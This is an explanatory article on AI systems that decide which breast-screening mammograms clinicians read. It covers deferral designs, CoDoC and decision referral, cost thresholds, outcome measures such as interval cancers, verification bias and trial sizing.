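# AI systems that decide which cases clinicians see: evidence from screening and other expert work

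## What a deferral system does in a screening service

Screening programmes examine people without symptoms to find disease early. Nearly all of them are healthy, but trained staff still have to look at every image or slide. A deferral system is an AI model in such a programme that gives each case a score, which determines whether the usual number of clinicians, fewer, or none look at it next. The model defers when it passes a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. In screening, this means it refers the case to a clinician to read. It clears a case when it gives a normal result without a clinician looking at it.

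Much of the evidence comes from breast screening. In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women from 50 up to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers. The cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 people screened, was 9.0. The government policy paper *Tackling the uptake challenge* (2026) estimates that the programme prevents 1,300 deaths a year. Screening also harms some women, who are treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have troubled them.

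### One mammogram, from X-ray to recall

A standard exam in the German programme has four images, two of each breast from different angles. One reader studies them and records them as normal or suspicious, and then a second reader does the same. This is called double reading, and it is the usual practice in European breast screening, while the United States mostly relies on one reader. English readers may be radiologists, senior radiographers or breast clinicians, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the records of 1,119,191 women.

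Second readers find cancers that first readers miss. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not see the first readers' opinions, called back another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000, and 530 more women without cancer went through further tests. Any scheme that drops a human read needs another way to find cancers like those 82.

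Some second readers can see the first reader's opinion. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they could not. Centres that hide the first opinion may differ from the others in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, it looks like a human version of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

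Disagreements go to arbitration, a further human decision. In the English data the two readers disagreed on roughly 3.5% of exams. Thirteen centres gave the deciding vote to a third reader and 33 to a group, and some also arbitrated exams that both readers found suspicious. German centres hold a consensus conference, with both readers and a head radiologist, whenever at least one reader finds an exam suspicious. These local rules greatly change the amount of work. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on exams from five UK services. The share of exams that went to arbitration ranged from 2.7% to 12.1% across those services.

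If the suspicion remains, the service recalls the woman for ultrasound, further X-ray views and perhaps a biopsy. Out of every 1,000 women in the English data, the first reader wanted to recall about 53, the service recalled 41 after arbitration, and about 9 of those 41 had cancer. The rest of the 1,000 got a normal result. A few of them later had an interval cancer, which is a cancer found after a normal result and before the next screening round.

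### The threshold, and a table of 1,000 women

A mammography model gives each exam a score. Someone then has to choose a threshold (also called the operating point), the score at which the handling of a case changes. A lower threshold flags more cancers but also more healthy women. A deferral system may need two thresholds. It clears exams that score below the lower one, sends exams that score above the upper one to extra readers, and leaves the rest to the usual process.

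Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1%, counting only the cancers that screening found. The table below shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, rounded to whole women. The bottom row shows the results for a system that clears everyone.

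| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the exam | 7 | 59 | 66 |
| Model does not flag the exam | 1 | 933 | 934 |
| A system that clears everyone | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns of the table, and predictive values come from the rows. Predictive values give the probability that a woman's result is correct. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged woman has cancer, which is 7 in 66, or about 11%. The negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged woman does not have cancer, which is 933 in 934, or 99.9%.

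The second number proves very little about safety, because even the system in the bottom row, which finds no cancer, gives normal results that are right 99.2% of the time. Clearing half the women by coin toss would do equally well on average, since about 4 of the 500 would have cancer. A useless system and a good one therefore differ by less than one percentage point on this measure. The difference is similarly small in real data. English double reading, with a sensitivity of about 82%, had a negative predictive value of 99.8%, and clearing every woman in that dataset would have scored 98.9%. It is more useful to measure the share of all cancers that end up among the cleared exams, and how many exams the service spares its readers in exchange.

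Predictive values also change with the population. If the model were used in a clinic where 80 women in 1,000 had cancer, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would rise from 11% to 57%.

The model's sensitivity of 91.3% is an overestimate because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. When Kelly and colleagues added the cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the model's sensitivity fell to 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

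### Prioritising, advising and deferring

Most products labelled "triage" do not defer cases. Some only reorder the worklist so that urgent-looking images come up sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined this type in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) as a device that alerts clinicians to time-sensitive images and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". A person still reads every image, but patients moved down the list may wait longer. In the UK, 26% of radiology departments use AI this way, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which questions whether such tools shrink the backlog or simply reorder it.

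Other software advises a reader, for example by marking a suspicious spot on the image. The reader still examines the whole exam and can ignore the mark. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) place all commercial breast AI in this category in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. They treat it as an optional aid that the radiologist may always overrule.

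Deferral in the full sense begins when the model's score determines who reads an exam. In the Swedish trial MASAI, low-risk exams went to one reader and high-risk exams to two. A service can also use the model as the second reader. If the model and the one human reader both find an exam normal, no second person sees it. A service goes furthest when it lets the model clear exams without a human reader. Under what researchers call decision referral, the model decides the exams it scores as confidently normal or highly suspicious and refers the uncertain ones.

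One German dataset shows how much the outcome of screening can depend on the rule for using a model's output, even when the model stays the same. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a system that tagged 262,055 of 461,818 exams as normal. The tag was only advice, and radiologists using the AI viewer saw it and still read the exam. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the tagged exams, out of 2,881 in the whole study. If the rule had been to clear tagged exams automatically, no radiologist would have read the exams with those 45 cancers.

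In practice, though, the line between advising radiologists and allocating their attention is less clear than on paper. Radiologists using the viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams with a normal tag and 67 seconds on the others. Easier images probably explain part of that gap, but if the tag itself also shortens reading time, the advice is already reducing the attention some exams get.

### Why services want it, and what can go wrong

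Double reading mammograms from 2.15 million women a year takes about 4.3 million reads before arbitration, and more than 99% of the women have no cancer that screening can find. Readers are also scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, expects it to reach 40% by 2030 on current trends, and forecasts that 22% of breast radiologists will retire. Demand may grow too, because recent guidelines extend mammography screening to women in their forties and early seventies, as Eisemann and colleagues note.

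AI that only advises has not relieved this pressure so far. Among UK departments that use AI to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters told the College that it had made no difference to their workload; 13% reported less work and 15% more. The census covers all of radiology and a single year, so it can't show whether the same is true of breast screening. The result is still unsurprising, because a person advised by AI still reads every image, and only deferral reduces the number of reads.

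The most serious danger is that the system misses a cancer and clears the exam, so no clinician reads it. Under double reading, one reader may catch a cancer that the other overlooks. The service's records also don't show the miss, because no clinician was there to disagree with the system's score.

Extra recalls are a more visible drawback. The model in the table flags 66 women per 1,000, whereas the English services in Cooper and colleagues' data recalled 41. Unless someone filters out the extra cases, more healthy women come back for tests. The arbitration panel usually does this filtering, so part of the work that the AI saves in reading is replaced by work in arbitration.

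Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with their model. Human reads before arbitration fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by only 32.1%, which matches these counts if one arbitration read takes as long as five ordinary reads. A reported workload saving is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts reads or time, and whether it includes arbitration. The work may also shift to different people, since some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate them.

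### The ladder of evidence

Testing usually starts on past exams, then moves to live cases with the output hidden, then to live use with people still reading everything, and finally to live use without human readers. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) describe a similar range in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, but caution that a hospital need not take the steps in order and that more automation is not inherently the goal. They think human review may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses.

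Past data are plentiful, and testing a model on them puts no patient at risk. Kelly and colleagues could test their model on 115,973 exams from 2015 and 2016 because the outcomes were already recorded. But when the model flags a woman whom the original readers did not recall, nobody knows what further tests would have found. Later follow-up helps, but a cancer that appears two years later may or may not have been detectable at the original exam.

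In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but its output stays hidden and does not affect care. Kelly and colleagues ran one at 12 London sites, on 9,266 exams. The model flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services involved, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The old data had not exposed this problem, and the team changed the threshold after about two weeks. Hospitals also call this kind of test "shadow mode", as in the NHS chest X-ray project in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found wide variation in how researchers describe and report silent trials, and no formal guidance for them. Even a well-run silent trial cannot show how readers will behave once they can see the score.

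Live use with human reading answers that question, and it provides data on real recalls, biopsies and cancers. Researchers can randomise it, which Poursoltan and colleagues prefer where feasible. They also warn that near-constant agreement between clinicians and the model can be falsely reassuring, because clinicians may be relying on the model sensibly or may have stopped checking. As long as somebody reads every exam, the readers will correct some of the model's misses, so a good result at this stage reflects the combined performance of the model and the readers.

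Only live use without human reading tests the clearing rule. A service can reduce the risk by having staff review some cleared cases soon afterwards, which Poursoltan and colleagues call human-on-the-loop. Otherwise, it learns of its errors when people develop symptoms or return for the next screening round. In England that round comes three years later, so a service that began clearing exams today would wait about three years for its first full count of missed cancers.

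## Deciding which cases the AI keeps and which it refers

Before a service uses AI to clear exams, it has to choose what a score will trigger. Most proposals follow one of five designs, which differ in how many reads they save and whether a person still looks at every exam. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) compared several designs by pooling 13 studies, most of them simulations on past data, with about 1.03 million exams in total.

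### Five ways to divide the reading

In the most familiar design, the model replaces the second reader. A person still reads every exam, so the number of ordinary reads falls by half, but arbitrating disagreements between the model and the reader can add work. In two large simulations in the review, the number of exams going to arbitration rose by 270% and 305%, although it fell by 21% in a live Swedish study. Across the studies of this design, Sossavi and colleagues found no clear change in cancer detection, with a ratio of 0.98 relative to double reading (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05).

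A service can instead assign one reader to low-scoring exams and two to high-scoring ones. In the MASAI trial, only exams with the top score of 10 got a second read. Reads fell by 44%, and the AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with double reading. This approach directs second reads to the exams most likely to need them, and a human still reads every exam. It's hard to say how much of the gain in detection came from the allocation, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on exams scoring 8 or more.

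Clearing the low scores saves more work because it removes both reads. Some versions also recall the women with the highest scores without asking a reader. The review pooled these versions with MASAI and found detection unchanged (a ratio of 1.02) and recalls down by 11%. The detection result is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers had chosen thresholds that would preserve sensitivity, and the biggest gain in the group came from MASAI, which clears no mammograms without a reader. In a Swedish simulation on 14,772 three-dimensional mammograms, clearing the low scores cut reads by 49% and recalls from 3.6% to 2.8%, but missed 6 of 127 cancers.

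A more cautious option keeps double reading and adds an AI check of the cases that human readers call normal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of this in Aberdeen. Among 10,889 women, the model flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Further human review led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Such a check can only add detections, but it also adds work. In Aberdeen, reads rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

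De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated combining the check with a way to reduce reads elsewhere, in which the model acted as second reader whenever it and the first reader both found an exam normal. The combination would have found 10.4% more cancers with about the same number of recalls. It would have cut reads by 31% if one person reviewed each flagged exam, but by only 19% if three did.

The fifth design learns its rule from past cases. For each score, it compares how often the model and the clinicians were right, and gives the decision to whichever is more likely to be right.

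The table applies each design to 100,000 screens. The clearing row assumes that the service clears 60% of exams; the other rows use proportions from published studies. The last row uses results from CoDoC, a learned rule, and is the only one that includes arbitration.

| Design | Human reads | Exams no clinician reads |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 200,000 | 0 |
| AI replaces the second reader | 100,000 | 0 |
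| One reader for low scores, two for high | about 112,000 | 0 |
| AI clears low scores | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| AI check after double reading | about 212,000 | 0 |
| Learned rule (CoDoC) | about 70,000 | about 67,000 |

### When a read is worth its cost

A simple cost rule shows where the line between clearing and referring should fall. Refer a case when

p·s·B > r + (1 − p)·f·c

The left side is the expected gain from a read, where p is the chance of disease given the score, s is the clinician's sensitivity on such cases, and B is the benefit of detecting the disease. The right side is the expected cost. Every read costs r, and healthy people are falsely recalled at the clinician's false-positive rate, f, with each false recall costing c. The benefit and the costs need a common unit, such as money. Solving for p gives a threshold of (r + f·c) / (s·B + f·c), above which the AI should refer the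 case.

Ranking cases only by p, the probability of cancer, ignores whether a clinician's read would help. Suppose we count each read as a loss of 1 unit, a false recall as a loss of 30 and a detection as a gain of 2,000, and clinicians wrongly recall 4% of healthy women. If clinicians catch 85% of cancers on one type of exam, a read is worthwhile once p passes 1.3 per 1,000. If dense tissue hides most tumours and they catch only 30%, p must pass 3.7 per 1,000. At a p of 2 per 1,000, the AI should therefore refer the first type of exam to a clinician and keep the second. A woman whose exam is hard to read may need a different test more than another read.

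The same rule applies to a second read if s is the chance that the second reader finds a cancer the first one missed. s is usually small. In the Dutch study described earlier, second readers read about 1,200 exams for each extra cancer they found. It makes sense to concentrate second reads on exams with high scores, where p is large enough to make up for a small s.

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, built nearly the same rule into a cost model for American single-reader screening. They priced a radiologist's assessment at $167, follow-up tests at $1,224 to $2,612, and a missed cancer at $756,156 to $1,157,866. With their figures for radiologists' accuracy, the rule is to refer any exam with a chance of cancer above about 0.4 per 1,000. They then used 18 algorithms to compare strategies on exams from a public contest. With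 the best algorithm, clearing low-scoring exams and referring the rest cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than using radiologists alone.

Those savings depend on the cost assigned to a missed cancer. For every miss, the model uses the average compensation a provider pays out, though many missed cancers never lead to a claim.

The best way to divide the work between AI and clinicians can change when the analysis counts health instead of lawsuits. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, the cheapest screening option left cases scoring 0 to 7 to AI alone and gave higher-scoring cases to one human reader. It saved €29,376 in screening costs but gained 5.2 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted for health), compared with 10.8 in the main scenario, which kept two readers for the higher-scoring cases.

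### A hypothetical service

Suppose a service performs 100,000 screening exams, 800 of them in women with cancer. The AI clears the 60% of exams with the lowest scores, which include 2% of the cancers. Two readers look at each of the other 40,000 exams. Reads fall from 200,000 to 80,000, not counting arbitration, and no reader sees the exams of 16 women with cancer.

At the 82% sensitivity of English double reading, two readers would have caught about 13 of the 16 cancers, and perhaps fewer, since cancers with low scores may be hard for people to see too. The service therefore saves about 9,200 reads for each cancer it misses that double reading would have caught. It also avoids some false recalls. English services recall about 32 healthy women per 1,000 screened. At that rate, the cleared exams would have led to about 1,900 false recalls, though low-scoring exams probably prompt fewer.

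The rule has to be applied at each score, because these averages can combine groups of exams with different cancer rates. Suppose 8 of the 16 cancers are in the 10,000 highest-scoring cleared exams. Double reading those exams would take 20,000 reads, or 2,500 for each cancer present. Double reading the other 50,000 would take 100,000 reads, or 12,500 for each cancer. A service could sensibly refer the first group and clear the second, but that option isn't visible in the overall result, where the AI clears 60% of exams, which contain 2% of the cancers.

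### CoDoC: learning where to defer

The cost rule needs s and f for each kind of case, and services rarely know them. CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, estimates the equivalent quantities from past data. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, most of them at Google and DeepMind, described it in a preprint that became a *Nature Medicine* paper in 2023. CoDoC works as a wrapper around an existing diagnostic model, whose inner workings it neither sees nor changes. It learns in four steps:

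1. The team gathers past cases that the diagnostic model did not train on. Each case supplies three inputs: the model's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true disease status from a biopsy or another reference test. CoDoC needs no images.
2. It splits the cases into four groups: diseased people whom clinicians flagged, diseased people whom they missed, healthy people whom they flagged and healthy people whom they passed. For each group it draws a smooth curve showing how common each score is.
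3. From these curves it calculates, at every score, whether deferring to the clinician would do better than accepting the model's verdict.
4. It defers wherever the clinician has the advantage. This typically produces a middle band of scores that go to clinicians, while the model settles the very low and very high ones.

The calculation in the third step depends on which verdict the model would give. Where it would say "healthy", the advantage of deferring is

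λ·P(score and clinician flags, given disease) − (1 − λ)·P(score and clinician flags, given no disease)

The user picks λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity. The first term corresponds to p·s·B in the cost rule, and the second to (1 − p)·f·c. This version has no penalty for deferring a case to a clinician, but a user can add one. When the model would classify a case as diseased, the effects are reversed, so deferring helps healthy people whom clinicians would clear and harms diseased people whom they would miss.

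The smoothing compensates for having few cancers in the data. A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the best combined result. With few diseased cases, many pairs tie, and the data don't show which will work on new patients. Smoothing avoids these ties because smooth curves cross zero at definite points. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on large datasets, and that smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

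Their main test used 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table gives the results, with CoDoC at settings that favour specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
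| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, and a 66% fall in clinician workload. The workload figure matches the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 reads per exam. But the specificities in the preprint imply a smaller fall in false positives of about 21%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women. That is still a useful gain, of roughly 8 fewer false recalls per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers also describe the version that defers to one reader as more accurate than double reading, but at the setting in the table its sensitivity was about three percentage points lower.

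Researchers ran two American tests of whether the approach works at new sites. At a community screening centre whose patients the diagnostic model had never seen, CoDoC matched the radiologists' 50.0% sensitivity and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, with roughly half the reads. The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists. The team had first tuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local exams, so the result is stronger evidence for local tuning than for moving a finished rule to a new site.

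The other American test, at NYU Langone Health in New York, used a different developer's model. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9%, reads fell by 53%, and sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% corresponds to one missed cancer.

The tuberculosis test is the most instructive because CoDoC partly failed. The data came from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a suspicious chest X-ray would lead to a laboratory test of sputum. CoDoC produced 5% to 15% fewer false positives than the AI alone for three of five commercial products, but brought no improvement for the two strongest.

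To give the method its best chance on those two, Dvijotham and colleagues then allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and let it learn from the test cases themselves, but there was still almost nothing to gain. There were almost no scores at which the radiologists outperformed the AI by enough to make a referral worthwhile. A clinician's read helps only if the clinician tends to be right where the model is wrong, and a service can check for that in its own records before buying a system.

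All these results are based on past readings, on the assumption that a radiologist who receives only the deferred cases would read them just as the original reader did. But the deferred cases are fewer and harder, and a different proportion of them have disease.

### One model used in two ways

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had already tested the simpler threshold search on German mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Several of them worked at Vara, the Berlin company that funded the study. The team chose two thresholds on one set of exams by calculating the combined result of model and radiologist. Under this method, called decision referral, the AI's decision stood for exams with scores outside the two thresholds, and the radiologist's original decision stood for the exams in between.

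The external test used exams from two screening sites not involved in development. It included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to resemble a real screening population.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral design | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The same model was worse than a radiologist when it decided every exam, but better than one when it decided only those it could classify with high confidence. It also correctly cleared 63.0% of exams. The improvement came from which exams it kept. The model scored a random cancer above a random normal exam 95.1% of the time across all exams and 98.2% of the time among those it kept.

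At one other threshold, the AI cleared 73.8% of exams, with sensitivity about equal to the radiologist's. At another, it cleared 44.5% and sensitivity reached 93.3%, but specificity dropped to 91.0%, below the radiologist's.

Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, which leaves a large gap in the comparison. Double reading therefore had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and interval cancers, which are the most relevant to deciding whether to clear a case, were missing. The study shows that the referral design can beat one radiologist at finding cancers that at least one of two radiologists had spotted, but it cannot show that the design beats double reading. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict, including false alarms.

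### From simulation to use

The German design has so far been tested further than CoDoC. *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* (Fisches and colleagues, 2024) compared seven designs on about 1.9 million exams from Germany, the UK and Sweden. According to Sossavi and colleagues, a version of decision referral that covered the whole programme did best, with 8.3% more cancers detected and 84% less work, though these figures are also simulated. Eisemann and colleagues studied a form of the design in live German screening, where radiologists still read every exam.

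Dutch researchers have since tested a variant in which the AI decides only when its output looks reliable. On more than 41,000 past exams, it cut radiologists' workload by 38% with similar recall and detection, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the team plans a prospective study. A prospective study has already tested letting the AI clear low-scoring exams, with radiologists leaving two-thirds of exams unread, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

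CoDoC's developers released its code. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), Dvijotham and Cemgil called the research "purely theoretical" and said they were working with outside partners to evaluate it. No published study discussed here reports a learned deferral rule in routine use. De Vries and colleagues list AI in use in some American clinics, in Hungary and in the Danish capital region, but mention no learned rule at any of them. This lack of reports is weak evidence that no such rule is in routine use, because the 2026 review searched only up to January 2024 and a vendor could build one into a product without announcing it.

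A learned rule needs clinicians' opinions on all kinds of cases, including those the AI will later keep. Once a service's clinicians stop reading those cases, it no longer collects the data needed to check whether the AI should still keep them. The model's scores may drift as equipment changes, and clinicians change jobs or gain experience. A service could keep sending readers a random sample of the exams the AI would otherwise clear and retrain the rule on the results, but the sample would have to be large because cancers are so rare among those exams.

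## Choosing the outcomes to measure

Once a service has picked a referral rule, it has to decide what would count as success. The outcomes it can measure earliest are generally the weakest evidence of success. It can count saved reads from the first day, but an effect on deaths takes decades to appear.

### Reads and recalls

Reads saved are easy to count, but the total has to include arbitration. Kelly and colleagues treated one arbitration read as equal to five ordinary reads, based on a 2005 study in which arbitration took an average of 132 seconds and an ordinary read took 25.

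Extra recalls can take far more staff time than reading X-rays. The UK National Screening Committee, or UK NSC (2023), which advises British governments on screening, points out that assessing recalled women takes a much larger workforce than reading does. Dropping the second read for 1,000 women saves about seven hours of staff time. If each assessment takes one hour of staff time, seven extra recalls would cancel that saving.

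The recall rate is available within weeks, but a fall is an improvement only if the service still finds the cancers. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, had 21 Dutch radiologists rate how suspicious each exam looked as they did their normal work, which gave 40,829 ratings. From these they estimated that flagging one percentage point more exams would find 0.29 extra cancers per 1,000 exams, or one for every 34 extra flags. Flagging one point fewer would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 15 flags avoided. These radiologists flagged only 2.26% of exams, so the trade-off will be different in countries that recall more women.

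Recall rates also depend on who attends. In Kelly and colleagues' data, first readers wanted to recall 11.8% of women at their first screen, against 5.5% of all women. If a service screened a higher proportion of first-time attenders after introducing AI, its recall rate would probably rise even if the software had no effect.

A rise in false alarms can look trivial when it is reported as a change in specificity, as Kelly and colleagues warn. They found a specificity of 95.2% for the first reader and 94.3% for the AI, which means the AI gave 57 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, 19% more than the first reader's 48.

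### How many cancers, and which ones

The cancer detection rate takes a few months to measure, because recalled women need further tests. A higher rate may mean that the service is finding dangerous cancers earlier, but it may also mean overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Unlike a false alarm, overdiagnosis involves a biopsy that correctly shows cancer. The woman is then treated, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she needed it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a range of published estimates for overdiagnosis, from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

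Later screening rounds help to show whether the extra cancers an AI system finds were caught early or overdiagnosed. Suppose the system finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. If those cancers would otherwise have surfaced within three years, the combined rate of interval cancers and cancers found at the next round should fall by one per 1,000. If it doesn't fall, the extra cancers were either overdiagnosed or growing so slowly that they would have surfaced later still.

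Screening can get worse even if the detection rate stays the same, for example if a system misses ten fast-growing cancers that would have been caught before but finds ten extra slow-growing ones. Tumour stage and type therefore matter too, and both are available from pathology reports soon after biopsy or surgery.

When Kelly and colleagues simulated AI as the second reader, the combination found 231 cancers that double reading had missed, and they classed 215 of these as higher risk. It missed 40 that double reading had found, 35 of them higher risk. "Higher risk" in this study included every invasive cancer, even small and slow-growing ones, so the label is weak evidence against overdiagnosis.

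The same problem affects the interpretation of MASAI. Most of its extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats this as a sign of real benefit. It may be, but overdiagnosed cancers can also have these features.

A fall in advanced cancers per 1,000 women over several years would be better evidence than a fall in the percentage of cancers that are advanced, which can mislead. If 10 of 50 cancers are advanced and AI finds 10 more small ones, the percentage drops from 20% to 17%, but just as many women have advanced disease.

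### Cancers that nobody looked for

When a study runs a model on past exams, the model may flag a woman whom the original readers cleared and who therefore had no biopsy at the time. If the data end there, the study counts her as healthy and the flag as a false alarm, even if she had a tumour. This is called verification bias, because whether a cancer enters the data depends on whether the original readers suspected it. In *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues judged most retrospective studies biased for this reason.

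Longer follow-up reduces the bias and can reverse the result. The table uses Kelly and colleagues' data, with the AI's counts calculated from the percentages they report. Every cancer diagnosed at the original screen counts as detected by double reading.

| Cancers counted | Total | Sensitivity of double reading | Sensitivity of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen | 876 | 100% | 91% |
| Adding interval cancers | 1,212 | 72% | 73% |
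| Adding next-round cancers | 2,001 | 44% | 54% |

The readers and the model made exactly the same decisions in all three rows. In the top row double reading cannot lose, because a cancer enters the count only if double reading found it. (The services' reported detection rate implies slightly more cancers than 876, which would raise the 44% to about 47%.)

Long follow-up can make the AI look better than it is. Some cancers found three years later did not exist, or were not visible, at the original exam. The model flagged 25.1% of the next-round cancers, but it also flagged about 6% of healthy women, so it would have flagged some of the women with next-round cancers by chance. It marked the correct breast in 85.7% of the next-round cancers it flagged, but the exact lesion in only 53.1%. An arbitration panel shown the wrong spot might well have dismissed the flag.

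Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, counted a flag as false only after two further normal screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. They reviewed 120 such Norwegian exams that two AI models had both scored in their top 5%. Around 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications alone, which radiologists mostly judged benign. However, requiring such strict follow-up excludes women who don't return. Kelly and colleagues made a similar exclusion and acknowledge that it may have removed women who struggle to attend.

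### Interval cancers

Interval cancers are the earliest outcome that overdiagnosis can't inflate, because they are diagnosed outside screening, typically through symptoms. The UK NSC's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) prioritised them for this reason.

Screening rounds are about two years apart in Norway and three in England, and the length of the interval affects the rate of interval cancers. Norway's programme had 1.8 per 1,000 exams, while Kelly and colleagues assumed 3.0 per 1,000 for British services without their own figure. A fair comparison needs rates that cover the same period and come from complete records. Kelly and colleagues found gaps in local databases and filled them by adding known interval cancers until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

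Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that the UK programme classes about 20% of them as missed when radiologists look back at the earlier mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 119 (31%) were missed in a Swiss programme. The radiologists could see no sign of the rest on the earlier mammograms.

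AI may detect signs that people can't, but estimates of the share of interval cancers it could catch range from about 5% to 78%, according to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*. Most of these estimates come from running AI on past exams, where no one had to act on its flags.

### How many women a trial needs

Interval cancers are also rare, so a trial has to be very large. Take 50,000 women in each arm and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000, which gives 90 in each. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between two rates is roughly

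√(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two arms. With 90 in each, this is 0.149. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.292, and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.34. A trial of 100,000 women that found identical rates would therefore be compatible with the AI preventing a quarter of interval cancers or causing a third more.

Precision improves only with the square root of the number of events, so halving the width of the interval on the log scale requires four times as many women. With 200,000 women per arm, the interval would run from 0.86 to 1.16.

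The limit on how many interval cancers AI can prevent makes this worse. Suppose AI prevents all those that radiologists could have seen, 20% of the total, and no others. The smaller trial would still probably not show a statistically significant reduction, because the expected counts would be 72 cases with AI and 90 without, a ratio of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.09.

### Judging a non-inferiority margin

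Many trials therefore test only whether the new method is not much worse. The researchers set a margin in advance, and the method passes if the whole confidence interval is within it. MASAI allowed a 20% rise in interval cancers, so the confidence interval for the ratio of the two arms' rates had to stay below 1.20. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports an upper limit of 1.18. The trial passed because the AI arm had fewer interval cancers. If the two arms had had equal rates, the upper limit in a trial of that size would have been about 1.34, and the trial would have failed. When the true rate is 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both arms, a trial needs about 260,000 women per arm to have an 80% chance of meeting a 20% margin.

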